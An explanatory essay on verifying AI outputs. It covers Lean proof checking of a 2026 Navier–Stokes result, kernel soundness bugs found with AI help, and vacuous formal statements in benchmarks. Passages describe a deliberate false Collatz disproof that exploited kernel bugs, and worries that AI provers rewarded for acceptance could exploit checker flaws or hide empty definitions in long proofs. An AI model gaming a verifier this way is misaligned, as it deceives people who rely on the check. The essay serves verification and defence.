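# Who can check an AI's output: expertise, access and public verifiability

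## What a person needs in order to run a check

AI systems now produce mathematical proofs, scientific calculations and candidate drugs, and the companies that build them publish claims about how safe they are. Anyone who wants to rely on such an output has to check it or trust someone who did. Some checks require a laptop and a download, while others require rare expertise, a laboratory, or records that the producer keeps private. How much other people can rely on the result of a check depends partly on how many people can run it and whether any of them is independent of the producer.

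On 8 September 2026, OpenAI made two claims that differ in this respect. One concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Since 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth motion under these equations can break down. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that a group of about 10,000 AI agents had proved that it can. Alongside the written proof, OpenAI released a version in Lean, a proof assistant that tests whether each step of a proof written in its language follows the rules. The files are public, and the instructions in the repository, OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, give two commands for rebuilding the proof on one's own computer.

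The other claim was about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of the rival company Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of this work before its release, though it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. A day later it went further, calling any influence from Buckmaster's recent Codex prompts impossible, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Testing either version of the denial would require OpenAI's own records. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* notes that anyone willing to run Lean can check the mathematics, but nobody outside the company can inspect the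 training process.

At first, only a few OpenAI employees could check the mathematics, as with the denial. OpenAI first described its result on a call with reporters. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that Buckmaster and Alpöge had by then published machine-checkable proofs of their own results, while OpenAI had published nothing. Once OpenAI published the files, anyone with a computer could check the same theorem.

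### Four requirements

A check is a procedure that takes a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict, accept or reject. To run one, a person needs the competence to carry it out and judge its result, the evidence to apply it to, the equipment and money it requires, and permission from whoever controls any of these. Only people who have all four can check an output, and that group can be very small even when each requirement is common on its own. Buckmaster knows his own unpublished arguments better than almost anyone and would be well placed to recognise them in a training log, but he doesn't have one. OpenAI's staff have the logs, but it is their word that is in question.

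Competence and equipment tend to go together. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, quotes a passage by Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch about a layman who wants to test a statement in astronomy. He has no access to an observatory, and if he did, he would not know how to use the instruments and might wreck them. If he still made an observation that contradicted the astronomers, he could rightly assume that the mistake was his. Without competence, then, a person who checks a claim and rejects it gives no one, including himself, a good reason to doubt it.

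Sometimes no single person is competent to run a check, and an organisation has to do it. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, from a series of experiments that cost perhaps $10 million. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five regional groups then worked through millions of photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. A participant told Hardwig that no one university or national laboratory could have done it. Hardwig adds that many authors of such a paper will not know how a given number in it came about.

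Checking a proof can cost far less than finding it, because a reader who rebuilds the proof does not repeat the search and needs neither the agents nor the model that ran them. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that, according to OpenAI's representatives, a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort on Navier–Stokes. An article in The Next Web raised the concern that only organisations with such budgets could reproduce results of this kind, which is true of the search but not of rebuilding the proof.

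Hardwig's account leaves out one requirement, which is permission. His layman lacks training, talent, time or instruments, but nobody refuses him access. For claims about AI systems, getting access is often the main obstacle. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, that the company has admitted to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. All four are competent to do such work elsewhere. The arrangement gives them access, under protocols that cover the scope of each assessment, a secure environment on site, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

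### Taking someone's word for it

Most people who accept the Navier–Stokes result have never opened Lean. People they have reason to believe have told them that Lean accepted the proof. Hardwig's formula for this situation is that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition *p*. A has evidence for *p*, while B has evidence about A, such as that A has the right training and really carried out the inquiry.

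Hardwig argues that B's reasons are not evidence for *p*. The case for *p* doesn't get stronger when B learns of A's evidence, and a chain of people who cite one another must end with someone who examined the evidence. He also imagines a third person, C, whose evidence against *p* can be answered only with A's evidence, not with B's trust in A.

The strong form of this argument is open to objection, because learning that a competent person has accepted a proof surely does make it reasonable to be more confident of the theorem. Hardwig foresaw this objection and offered a weaker claim, that B's reasons depend logically on A's. The weaker claim is enough for counting checks. If a thousand people accept a result because one laboratory vouched for it, only one check has taken place, and an error in that check misleads all thousand.

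Hardwig thought that a layman who insists on judging each matter for himself ends up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers, so B should not try to check everything. The layman can still sensibly question the expert, for example by asking whether she has a stake in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig observed that such suspicions count for more when a layman raises them than when a peer does, because peers can test the argument itself and find out a biased colleague.

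Commentators do not have the logs, so they have had to judge OpenAI's denial by the company's conduct, whereas someone who doubts the theorem does not need such indirect evidence. The Next Web took OpenAI's offer to recognise Buckmaster and Alpöge's priority as a sign that the company did not consider the allegation baseless. But by OpenAI's account, it made the offer when it finished its project on 6 September, before Buckmaster had published his statement, so the offer reveals little about what the company thought of the allegation.

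### Evidence that depends on how it was made

Mathematicians rely on one another's word less than most people do, and they work to keep it that way. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, set out to explain why they publish proofs that have gaps or run to thousands of pages, yet refuse to accept a "probabilistic proof" even when its author can make the chance of error as small as she likes. The philosopher Don Fallis had argued that no good reason to do with knowledge justifies treating these proofs differently.

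Easwaran's main example is the Miller–Rabin test, a fast way to check whether a large number *N* is prime. The tester picks a smaller number at random and does a quick calculation that may show *N* is composite. No smaller number shows this if *N* is prime, but at least three quarters of them do if *N* is composite. A composite *N* therefore passes one random pick with probability at most 1/4, and *k* independent picks with probability at most (1/4)^*k*. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that *N* is composite after it passes *k* picks are at most the odds beforehand multiplied by (1/4)^*k*. With fifteen picks, this multiplier is below one in a billion.

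The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, filled about 10,000 pages by dozens of authors. Easwaran agreed with Fallis that those pages almost certainly contained some invalid steps. Mathematicians still accepted the theorem, so the amount of doubt cannot explain why they are reluctant to accept the primality test.

Easwaran's explanation is that the reader can't tell from the page how the author chose her numbers. Suppose she prints all fifteen with the calculations, so that the reader can redo every one. Up to a quarter of the numbers below a composite *N* fail to expose it as composite, so for a large *N* a dishonest author could often collect a hundred of them and print those. An honest author knows that she picked at random, which makes the numbers overwhelming evidence for her, but the reader has only her word for that. Easwaran calls a proof transferable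 when a competent expert can become convinced by considering the steps alone, without needing to know how anyone arrived at them, and the printed primality test fails this condition.

Mathematicians could try to fix this by agreeing on a public list of test numbers, perhaps drawn from the digits of π, but an author who is free to choose *N* could then look for an *N* that suits the list. The reader could instead run the test again with his own random numbers. Easwaran grants that this works, but says the reader then has fresh evidence, as when a second laboratory repeats an experiment. The result is reproducible, but the author's own proof still has not transferred to anyone. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, rejected the distinction, arguing that parts of Easwaran's definition do not suit the question and that randomized arguments transfer under any suitable definition.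 Fallis partly conceded Easwaran's point in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*. He acknowledged that he had earlier considered only what proofs do for individual mathematicians, whereas the benefit Easwaran had in mind goes to the community, which can recheck old arguments when standards of rigour change.

The dispute matters little in practice for prime numbers, because a rerun takes moments on any computer. But when a rerun takes years or millions of dollars, most readers will only ever have the author's report.

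Easwaran placed computer proofs near the border because a reader can inspect the program and verify any part of its reasoning, but still relies on a machine for the whole. The Navier–Stokes files fit that description. They also have the property he cared about most, which is that the theorem does not depend on whether the agents that wrote them were careful, lucky or trying to deceive. OpenAI's denial lacks this independence because it concerns only how the proof came about.

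### Whom a proof can convince

A result is publicly verifiable if anyone can check it from published material alone, without the producer's cooperation. This depends on access, and it differs from transferability. A handwritten proof in a narrow field may transfer perfectly well to the few people who can follow it. Anyone can run a Lean file, including people who understand very little of what it means for Lean to accept the proof.

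At the other extreme, cryptographers can make a proof that convinces only one person, called the designated verifier. They do this by making sure that she could have forged an identical-looking proof herself. She knows she didn't, but outsiders don't, so the proof wouldn't persuade them even if she posted all of it online. She is in much the same position as the mathematician who picked her own random numbers, except that her inability to convince others is deliberate. An outside assessor working inside an AI company is in a different position, because the company could lift the confidentiality rules that limit what the assessor may show, and the evidence could then persuade others.

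Both ideas apply to the second row of the table below, where a customer wants to know that an answer came from the expected model. The proof refers to a commitment, a short published value that ties the owner to one hidden model, so the owner cannot swap models later without being detected.

| AI output | Competence | Evidence | Equipment and money | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Little to run the program; command of the field and of the formal language to read the theorem | The published proof files | An ordinary computer and free software | None |
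| Proof that a given model produced an output | Little to run the program; cryptography to judge what the proof covers | The output, the proof and the commitment | Usually modest for the checker, heavy for the producer | None if the proof is public; a designated-verifier proof convinces only its addressee |
| Physics calculation | Training in the particular subfield | The derivation, with any code and data | A specialist's time, sometimes large computers | None once the material is public |
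| Drug candidate | Pharmacology, clinical medicine, statistics | Laboratory and patient measurements, which somebody must first make | A laboratory, then trials lasting years | Regulators, ethics boards, patients and the drug's owner |
| Company's safety claim | Experience in testing AI systems | The model, and often its internals, logs and internal documents | Computing time and skilled staff | The company, on terms it sets or negotiates |

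Producers can change some of these entries whenever they choose. A company that released its logs would give outsiders both evidence and permission, as OpenAI did for its theorem. But a drug trial still needs patients whatever the company publishes, and a physics derivation posted online still needs a physicist to check it. Checking also goes from easier than finding to harder as one moves down the table. Rebuilding the Navier–Stokes proof takes very little work compared with the search that produced it, while drug trials can cost far more than the computing that suggested the molecule.

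### Who can, who does, and who can tell

Even when people can run a check, they may not have done so. Fallis acknowledged that mathematicians reading a paper mostly test only a few steps, and Hardwig noted that scientists seldom repeat an experiment unless it is important and something about it seems suspicious. AI has widened the gap between what people could check and what they do check. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts at once, with Lean versions for about 42% of the main results. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, judge this more than human referees could read in any reasonable time. They expect software to do most of the checking, if anybody does it, and AI agents to increasingly operate the software.

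A person also needs to know whether the check addressed the right thing. Eigner and colleagues distinguish between the claim an author makes in words, the artefact the machine runs, and the verdict that comes back. A sound tool gives a reliable verdict on the artefact, but it does not compare the artefact with the claim. A statistics package can correctly report the result of a different test from the one the paper describes. In formal mathematics, a person must confirm that the theorem in Lean is equivalent to the one mathematicians set out to prove, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted in reporting the Navier–Stokes result.

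Far fewer people can do this than can type two commands. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow remarked that nobody needs to write Lean code by hand any more, since AI will generate it. He also said that researchers have begun to use a Lean proof as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. A reader commented, "unless you know lean, you don't know what you have formalized."

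## Proof checkers that anyone can run

When a person rebuilds OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a small program inside Lean called the kernel checks it. Most of Lean lies outside the kernel, including the editor, the language in which people write proofs, and the tools that help them search for one. Bugs in those parts can waste an author's time, but they should not let a false theorem through, because the kernel still has to check what they produce.

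### How a kernel checks a proof

In ordinary programming, 3 has the type "whole number", and a program that tries to divide by a word fails to compile because a word has the wrong type. In Lean, a type can also be a mathematical statement, and an expression, or term, of that type is a proof of the statement. To check a proof, Lean's kernel works out the term's type and compares it with the theorem.

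Take the theorem that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold:

```lean
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem, with `h` standing for an assumed proof of "P and Q". The lines after `by` are tactics, which are instructions for building a term. Here `constructor` splits the goal into two halves, and the next two lines supply a proof of each. Lean runs the tactics and produces a term equivalent to this one:

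```lean
fun P Q h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The kernel receives the term and the statement, without the tactics. By assumption, `h` has the type P ∧ Q. The rule for `right` turns a proof of A ∧ B into a proof of B, so `h.right` has the type Q. Likewise, `h.left` has the type P. `And.intro` combines a proof of A and a proof of B into a proof of A ∧ B. Here its arguments are `h.right` and `h.left`, in that order, so the whole term has the type Q ∧ P. This matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the arguments were swapped, the term would have the type P ∧ Q and the kernel would reject it.

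Sometimes two types match only after a calculation. To accept that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, the kernel has to evaluate the left-hand side. Long proofs can require an enormous number of these calculations, so kernels save time with shortcuts, such as storing the results of earlier comparisons. But the shortcuts also make the kernel larger and harder to get right.

People can check a proof this way without understanding it. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a theorem whose proof had obsessed him for much of the previous year and still left him with small doubts. According to slides from Lean (2026), Johan Commelin's team verified the proof with only minor corrections, and even simplified it, "without fully understanding the proof". The kernel can also check a fluid mechanics proof for a reader who knows nothing about the subject, though the reader still has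 to find out whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant.

### Four checks of increasing strength

Running the kernel once is not always enough. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four checks, and which ones a person needs depends on how much they trust whoever wrote the proof. The manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to trick the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious group. This caution makes sense even if the AI system intends no harm, because if it searches for anything that Lean will accept, it may find a flaw in Lean before it finds a proof.

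The simplest check is to look for the blue double check marks that Lean's editor shows beside a theorem when the kernel has accepted its proof, given everything the file imports. This catches gaps in the proof itself and unintentional bugs in tactics. But the user has to trust that the people who wrote every imported library were honest, stated their own theorems correctly and added no false assumptions. A theorem that depends on an unfinished lemma elsewhere still gets its check marks.

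Building a project from the command line without errors or warnings gives the same assurance as the check marks, so someone who runs the two commands for OpenAI's proof has done only the weakest of the four checks. The first command also downloads ready-made files for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and the user's computer does not recheck them.

Check marks can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows them beside a nonsensical proof of that theorem. The flaw was in a Lean function that extracts pieces of text, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company found it while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6.

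The next check is the command `#print axioms`, which lists every assumption behind a theorem, including those in the libraries it uses. Three standard axioms are harmless. An unfinished lemma adds another axiom to the list, because authors write the placeholder `sorry` where a proof is missing, and Lean treats it as an assumption. The list also shows whether Lean accepted the result of compiled code without checking it, in which case the user has to trust Lean's compiler as well. The list does not show whether a program added a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. Libraries can contain such programs, so the user still depends on the library authors' honesty.

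A tool called lean4checker deals with that problem by reading the proofs that Lean stored on disk and running them through the kernel again, which also catches some bugs in Lean's own bookkeeping. The user then has to trust only that no library author is, in the manual's words, "very cunningly malicious". Such an author could corrupt the stored files, whose format lean4checker does not validate. Worse, Lean code can do anything on the user's computer while a project builds, and if it takes over the machine, no later check on that machine is reliable.

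The manual recommends comparator for proofs from a source that may be malicious. The person who wants the proof, or someone they trust, writes a challenge file containing the theorem and its definitions but no proof. The producer supplies a solution file. Comparator then builds the solution in a sandbox, which keeps the producer's code away from the rest of the computer, and exports the proof as data to be checked outside the sandbox. It accepts the solution only if its statements match the challenge exactly, including every definition they use, the proof uses no forbidden axioms, and every kernel the user selected accepts the proof.

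Lean now ships with five kernels for this purpose. One is the official kernel. The manual describes two others, con-leche and con-ron, as verified, meaning that they have been proved correct. The remaining two are lean4lean, which is partly verified, and nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

Someone who uses comparator doesn't need to trust the producer of the proof, but they still rely on the people who built comparator and the sandbox, and on at least one of the kernels to reject any false proof. They also assume that Lean's logic contains no contradiction. Mathematicians have good grounds for this assumption. *Lean4Lean* (2024) recounts that Mario Carneiro showed the logic to be consistent relative to standard set theory with some additions.

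The challenge file is a more practical concern. According to a copy of its README on codeKK, OpenAI's repository has instructions for running comparator and a folder of accompanying challenges. An outsider who uses those challenges without reading them is trusting OpenAI to have stated the theorem correctly, which comparator cannot check.

### What a check costs

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public site that runs Lean proof checkers on a common set of tests. On 28 November 2026 it listed 36 checkers in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran and TeX, a typesetting language. The tests included 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject, 150 valid ones that it should accept, and 30 unusual cases where either verdict is acceptable.

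The largest valid test is all of Mathlib, which contains more than 270,000 theorems. The official kernel checks it in 33.7 minutes using 9.9 GB of memory. The "navier-stokes-euler" test takes the same kernel 11.2 minutes and 2.5 GB, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*. The fastest checker on the list, nano-lean, checks Mathlib in about a minute and "navier-stokes-euler" in roughly 16 seconds.

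These are virtual times, which the Arena calculates by counting the processor's instructions and assuming a fixed rate of six billion a second, so that results from different machines are comparable. Mathlib's 33.7 minutes correspond to about 12 trillion instructions. A slower processor would take longer in real time, while a checker that splits the work across several cores could finish sooner. But a good laptop can easily do either job.

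The name "navier-stokes-euler" matches OpenAI's repository, which contains proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the related Euler equations. But the proof in the test could instead be from Buckmaster and Alpöge, who have published machine-checkable proofs in the same area.

Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept this test, eight decline it, crash or run out of time, and one, lean4lean, rejects it after 76 seconds. The Arena lists the proof as valid, and lean4lean is probably at fault. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, it also rejects six other valid tests, five of which belong to a group designed to compare the checkers' speed. Trouble with heavy calculations therefore seems more likely than a hidden error in the proof. Lean4lean accepts none of the 97 invalid tests, so on this evidence its errors are limited to rejecting valid proofs.

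Still, a person who ran only the official kernel and lean4lean would get one acceptance and one rejection, and running them again would not settle which was right. They would have to find the step at which lean4lean stopped and work out whether the proof broke a rule there or lean4lean applied the rule wrongly. Few users know enough about how kernels work to do that.

Comparator doesn't resolve such a disagreement either. It accepts a proof only if every selected kernel does, so a run that included this version of lean4lean would reject the proof. This rule makes it harder for a false proof to get through, but it also lets a single faulty kernel block a correct proof.

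### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

In July 2026, two proof-checking kernels returned the same wrong result for a proof about the Collatz conjecture, a problem nearly a century old. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the conjecture is false. It contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a slightly outdated version of nanoda accepted it, but Kumar had exploited a bug in the official kernel. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the disproof as a cheeky way to launch his company, which uses a rival checker, Candle. Kumar co-wrote Candle, which has a formal proof of its own correctness.

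Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof of the Collatz conjecture to a short proof of False and reported it to Lean's developers. False is Lean's name for a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from False, so a kernel that accepts a proof of it can be made to accept a proof of anything, and the Collatz conjecture was just a well-known example. Programmers call such a flaw a soundness bug.

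*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers' account of the incident, excerpted by skybrian, explains that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs in the checkers, not on a flaw in Lean's logic. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. Nanoda checked that part, but older versions missed a different mistake. The proof contained an expression that the official kernel never inspected and that older versions of nanoda accepted.

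Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and a patched version of Lean came out the same day. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and a fix for it was available a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models had recently become good enough to find bugs like this.

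Comparator would not have helped a user who relied on the official kernel. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes for the patched version, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug worked even through comparator, and anyone who handles possibly malicious proofs should update nanoda as well. An up-to-date nanoda would have rejected the proof, so this second kernel protected only users who had installed an update within the previous few days.

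People who read the proof did better than the two programs. According to the LessWrong post, anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat, and so could the AI model Claude. But a disproof of a famous conjecture attracts suspicious readers, and a false lemma deep in a long, otherwise correct proof might not. The post's author has bet that within a year a false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

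The developers then examined the kernel more widely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), dated 10 August, lists twelve changes to it. They include fixes for the Collatz bug, for a second soundness bug that affected users of comparator, and for several that did not, as well as extra checks meant to catch mistakes that nobody had yet found. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, also promised to invest in more testing and more independently written kernels.

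### AI searches for kernel bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI that summer. A few days before Kumar published his disproof, Patrick Hulin found a different soundness bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes it as less serious, because an attacker could use it only by running a program alongside the kernel, and an attacker who could do that could already cheat in cruder ways. Comparator prevents this by keeping the producer's programs in the sandbox.

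In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more ways to prove False, which he had found with the company's internal models. The fixes came on 21 August in *Lean 4.33.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026). One bug came from a shortcut of the kind described above. The kernel stored earlier comparisons in a way that made its answer depend on their order. Another was a faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition. The third was in the software that manages Lean's memory, outside the kernel proper, and exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory.

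Lean's developers fixed eight soundness problems between 22 July and 21 August, counting only the changes that the release notes describe as soundness fixes. *Lean4Lean* had reported in 2024 that nobody had ever found a soundness bug in the kernel of the previous major version, Lean 3. The comparison makes the current kernel look worse than it probably is. Nobody had used models as strong as these to look for bugs in Lean 3, so its clean record is weak evidence that it had none. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post on the Collatz case, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

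These bugs give little reason to doubt the mathematics already formalised in Lean. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that all three of Selsam's exploits required deliberately constructed input, and that ordinary Lean code would not trigger them. The Collatz exploit likewise had to send its faulty definition directly to the kernel, because the part of Lean that handles ordinary code would have caught it. A mathematician would be very unlikely to do this by accident, but the danger is more realistic with proofs from AI systems that are rewarded whenever Lean accepts their work.

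### How much a second kernel helps

From the start, Lean's developers presented the existence of several external checkers as a reason to trust it. If two kernels fail independently, and each would miss a given honest mistake one time in a thousand, both would miss it only one time in a million. This calculation does not apply to someone trying to deceive the kernels, who needs one exploitable bug in each and a way to trigger both from the same file. The Collatz disproof combined two unrelated bugs, so their independence did not prevent it.

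The summer's bugs nevertheless show that kernels differ in what they catch. The table compares the official kernel with the two external ones discussed most in the release notes.

| Route to a false proof | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked part of a type definition (Collatz) | Accepted it | Old version accepted the Collatz proof; updated version did not have either bug | Had the same bug |
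| Faulty test for propositions | Accepted it | Accepted it | Probably did not have the bug |
| Comparisons that depended on their order | Accepted it | Caught it | Not reported |
| Memory overflow | Accepted it | Unaffected | Written in Lean, so shares the memory software |

Neither external kernel was enough by itself. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because it copies the official kernel's treatment of type definitions, and nanoda had the same error as the official kernel in how it handled propositions. Someone running up-to-date versions of both would probably have caught all four, but would also have had to deal with lean4lean's false rejections.

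The memory bug also shows that two kernels with different code can fail together if both depend on the same underlying software. Even a verified kernel can fail this way. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a proof that its code is correct does not rule out a fault in the software that runs the code. Con-ron is written in Rust and avoids that particular dependence.

The 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena are not all independent. Two are different versions of the official kernel, and the Arena describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation". Another, nanobruijn, is a modified copy of nanoda, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* reports that Claude wrote all the changes. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes a kernel written entirely by AI agents. That kernel accepts two of the Arena's invalid proofs, and altogether nine of the listed checkers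 accept at least one. AI has made new kernels easy to write, but somebody still has to find out which of them are reliable, and kernels written by the same model may repeat the same mistakes.

### Who can audit a kernel

Millions of people could run these programs, but the published accounts of the July and August bugs credit only a handful of people with finding, analysing or fixing them. Someone who can run a kernel but cannot read its code has to take those people's word that it works.

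AI may enlarge this group, as Hulin's discovery with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. Selsam's search is a less encouraging example, because outsiders did not have the models he used, and his employer also produces proofs that Lean is supposed to check. OpenAI reported what it found, which benefited everyone who uses Lean. But a producer that finds such bugs first could keep them secret, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

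Public proof files limit the damage from an undiscovered bug, since anyone can recheck an old proof with a newer kernel. The official kernel that accepted "navier-stokes-euler" in the Arena was version 4.35.0, released after all eight holes were fixed, so none of them explains why it accepted the proof. If the producer had published only a certificate that Lean had accepted the proof, nobody else could have rechecked it after the fixes.

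Everyone else can also use what the few auditors find. Once someone finds an invalid proof that one kernel accepts, others can test the remaining kernels with it. The Arena includes its 97 invalid proofs in an 8.4 MB download, so the author of a new kernel can test it on all of them without asking permission.

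## Judging whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel has no access to the English sentence that mathematicians care about. To find out whether a formal theorem matches it, someone has to read the formal statement, the definition of each term in it, and the definitions those depend on, until they reach ones they already trust.

A statement can be true only because it is empty:

```lean
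theorem nonsense (n : ℕ) (h : n < 0) : n = 7 := by
  omega
```

According to this theorem, every natural number below zero equals 7. There are no such numbers, so the theorem is true and Lean proves it at once. The impossible condition is easy to see here, but in research mathematics a reader may have to trace it through several definitions.

### A fluid that fills no space

In January 2026, users of the Lean community's forum found two flaws of this kind in a formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Tim Freeman's thread, *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes* (2026), concerned David Budden's claim to have a Lean proof that the equations are well behaved. Nobody in the discussion had seen a complete proof, but Tomas Skrivan looked up the formal statement Budden said he was using, from a public repository of Millennium Prize problems, and thought it was wrong.

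In that repository, each solution came with a real number T, the time up to which it lasted. The definition of a solution that lasts forever required T to equal infinity. No real number equals infinity, so no solution could qualify. Mirek Olšák confirmed this with a Lean proof a few lines long.

A solution also came with a domain, the region of space where the equations have to hold. The repository gave the domain a default value, and its author had apparently assumed that nobody could change it, but in Lean anyone who constructs a solution can replace a default. A solution counted as breaking down, roughly, if no other solution lasted longer. At Skrivan's suggestion, Olšák took an arbitrary solution, replaced its domain with the empty set and added one to T. The new domain had no points where the equations could fail, so the altered solution passed every test and outlasted the original.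 This works for any solution, so none could count as breaking down.

Under these definitions, smooth solutions never last forever and never break down. Olšák posted his file as a joke "solution" to the prize problem. Both of his proofs are correct, and a kernel should accept them.

Skrivan worried that an AI system might discover such a trick and hide it in a long, plausible proof. Jason Rute, another participant, was less worried about Millennium problems than about smaller theorems that few people would examine.

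### An audit of five benchmarks

Benchmarks, the problem sets researchers use to measure theorem-proving AI, are a good place to look for ordinary mistakes in formal statements. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited 13 released variants of five widely used benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. They wrote programs that search Lean statements for risky patterns, such as a division where the denominator might be zero. When a program finds one, it tries to prove that the risky case cannot occur, and it reports the pattern only if the proof attempt fails.

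Many of these patterns are risky because Lean's library gives every operation a result, even where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one. In one problem in the audit, the set M contains a² + 1 and the set N contains b² − 4b + 5, for all positive whole numbers a and b. The task is to prove that N contains all of M and at least one other number. On paper, both sets contain 2, since a = 1 and b = 1 each give it. In Lean's natural numbers, 1 − 4 is 0, so b = 1 gives 5 instead. No other b gives 2 either, so the formal statement is false and no prover can solve the problem.

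The programs reported 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 have a certificate that a machine can check, such as a counterexample to the theorem or a proof that its hypotheses contradict one another. Exactly half of the 398 are uses of axioms or unfinished proofs in one benchmark, ProverBench. The remaining 4,435 are warnings, and many may be harmless.

These totals do not give an error rate, because the 13 variants overlap heavily. Seven are versions of the miniF2F benchmark, and two of those contain identical statements. The largest variant, FormalMath, has 141 certified findings among 5,560 problems, so the programs proved a defect in at most 2.5% of its statements. The true share of faulty statements could be much higher, since a program that looks for patterns cannot detect a sensible theorem that differs from the intended one. In one geometry problem, for example, the formal version omitted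 the condition that 997 points were distinct.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested whether language models could find errors of meaning in 92 problems whose errors were already known. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct, so a person would have had to dismiss about three false alarms for each real error. Stronger models have appeared since, so these figures probably understate what AI reviewers can do now.

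Mistakes in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 statements that had been impossible to prove. Of two provers that had solved none of them, one then solved three and the other solved two. In another benchmark, mistakes had made some theorems too easy, and correcting the statements lowered the scores.

An unexpectedly easy proof can also reveal that a formal statement doesn't say what was meant. An AI system called Aristotle solved the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124, but the formal version it solved was weaker than the problem he had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

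### What the Navier–Stokes theorems state

For Navier–Stokes, a reviewer can compare the Lean theorem with an official text. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, describes a fluid by its velocity u and pressure p, which must satisfy

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f

and a second equation that keeps the fluid from being compressed. Here ν is the viscosity and f is an outside force, such as gravity. The prize requires a proof of any one of four statements:

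| Statement | Space | Outside force | What it asserts | After OpenAI's proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth start leads to a solution that stays smooth forever | Open |
| B | Repeating like tiles | None | The same | Open |
| C | Unbounded | Smooth | For some start and some force, no such solution exists | Proved |
| D | Repeating like tiles | Smooth | The same | Proved |

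In OpenAI's construction, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. The fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time, while its energy stays finite. This proves C and D, which is enough to settle the prize problem. It does not refute A or B, because they concern fluids with no outside force.

One can choose any incompressible velocity that becomes infinite, choose a pressure, and solve the equation for the force f, but f will usually become infinite too. The hard part is making the large terms cancel so precisely that f stays smooth. According to Quanta Magazine, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, breaks down under a force that is not smooth. A formal statement with a faulty definition of "smooth" could therefore turn the prize problem into a far easier one, even though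 the theorem would look almost the same.

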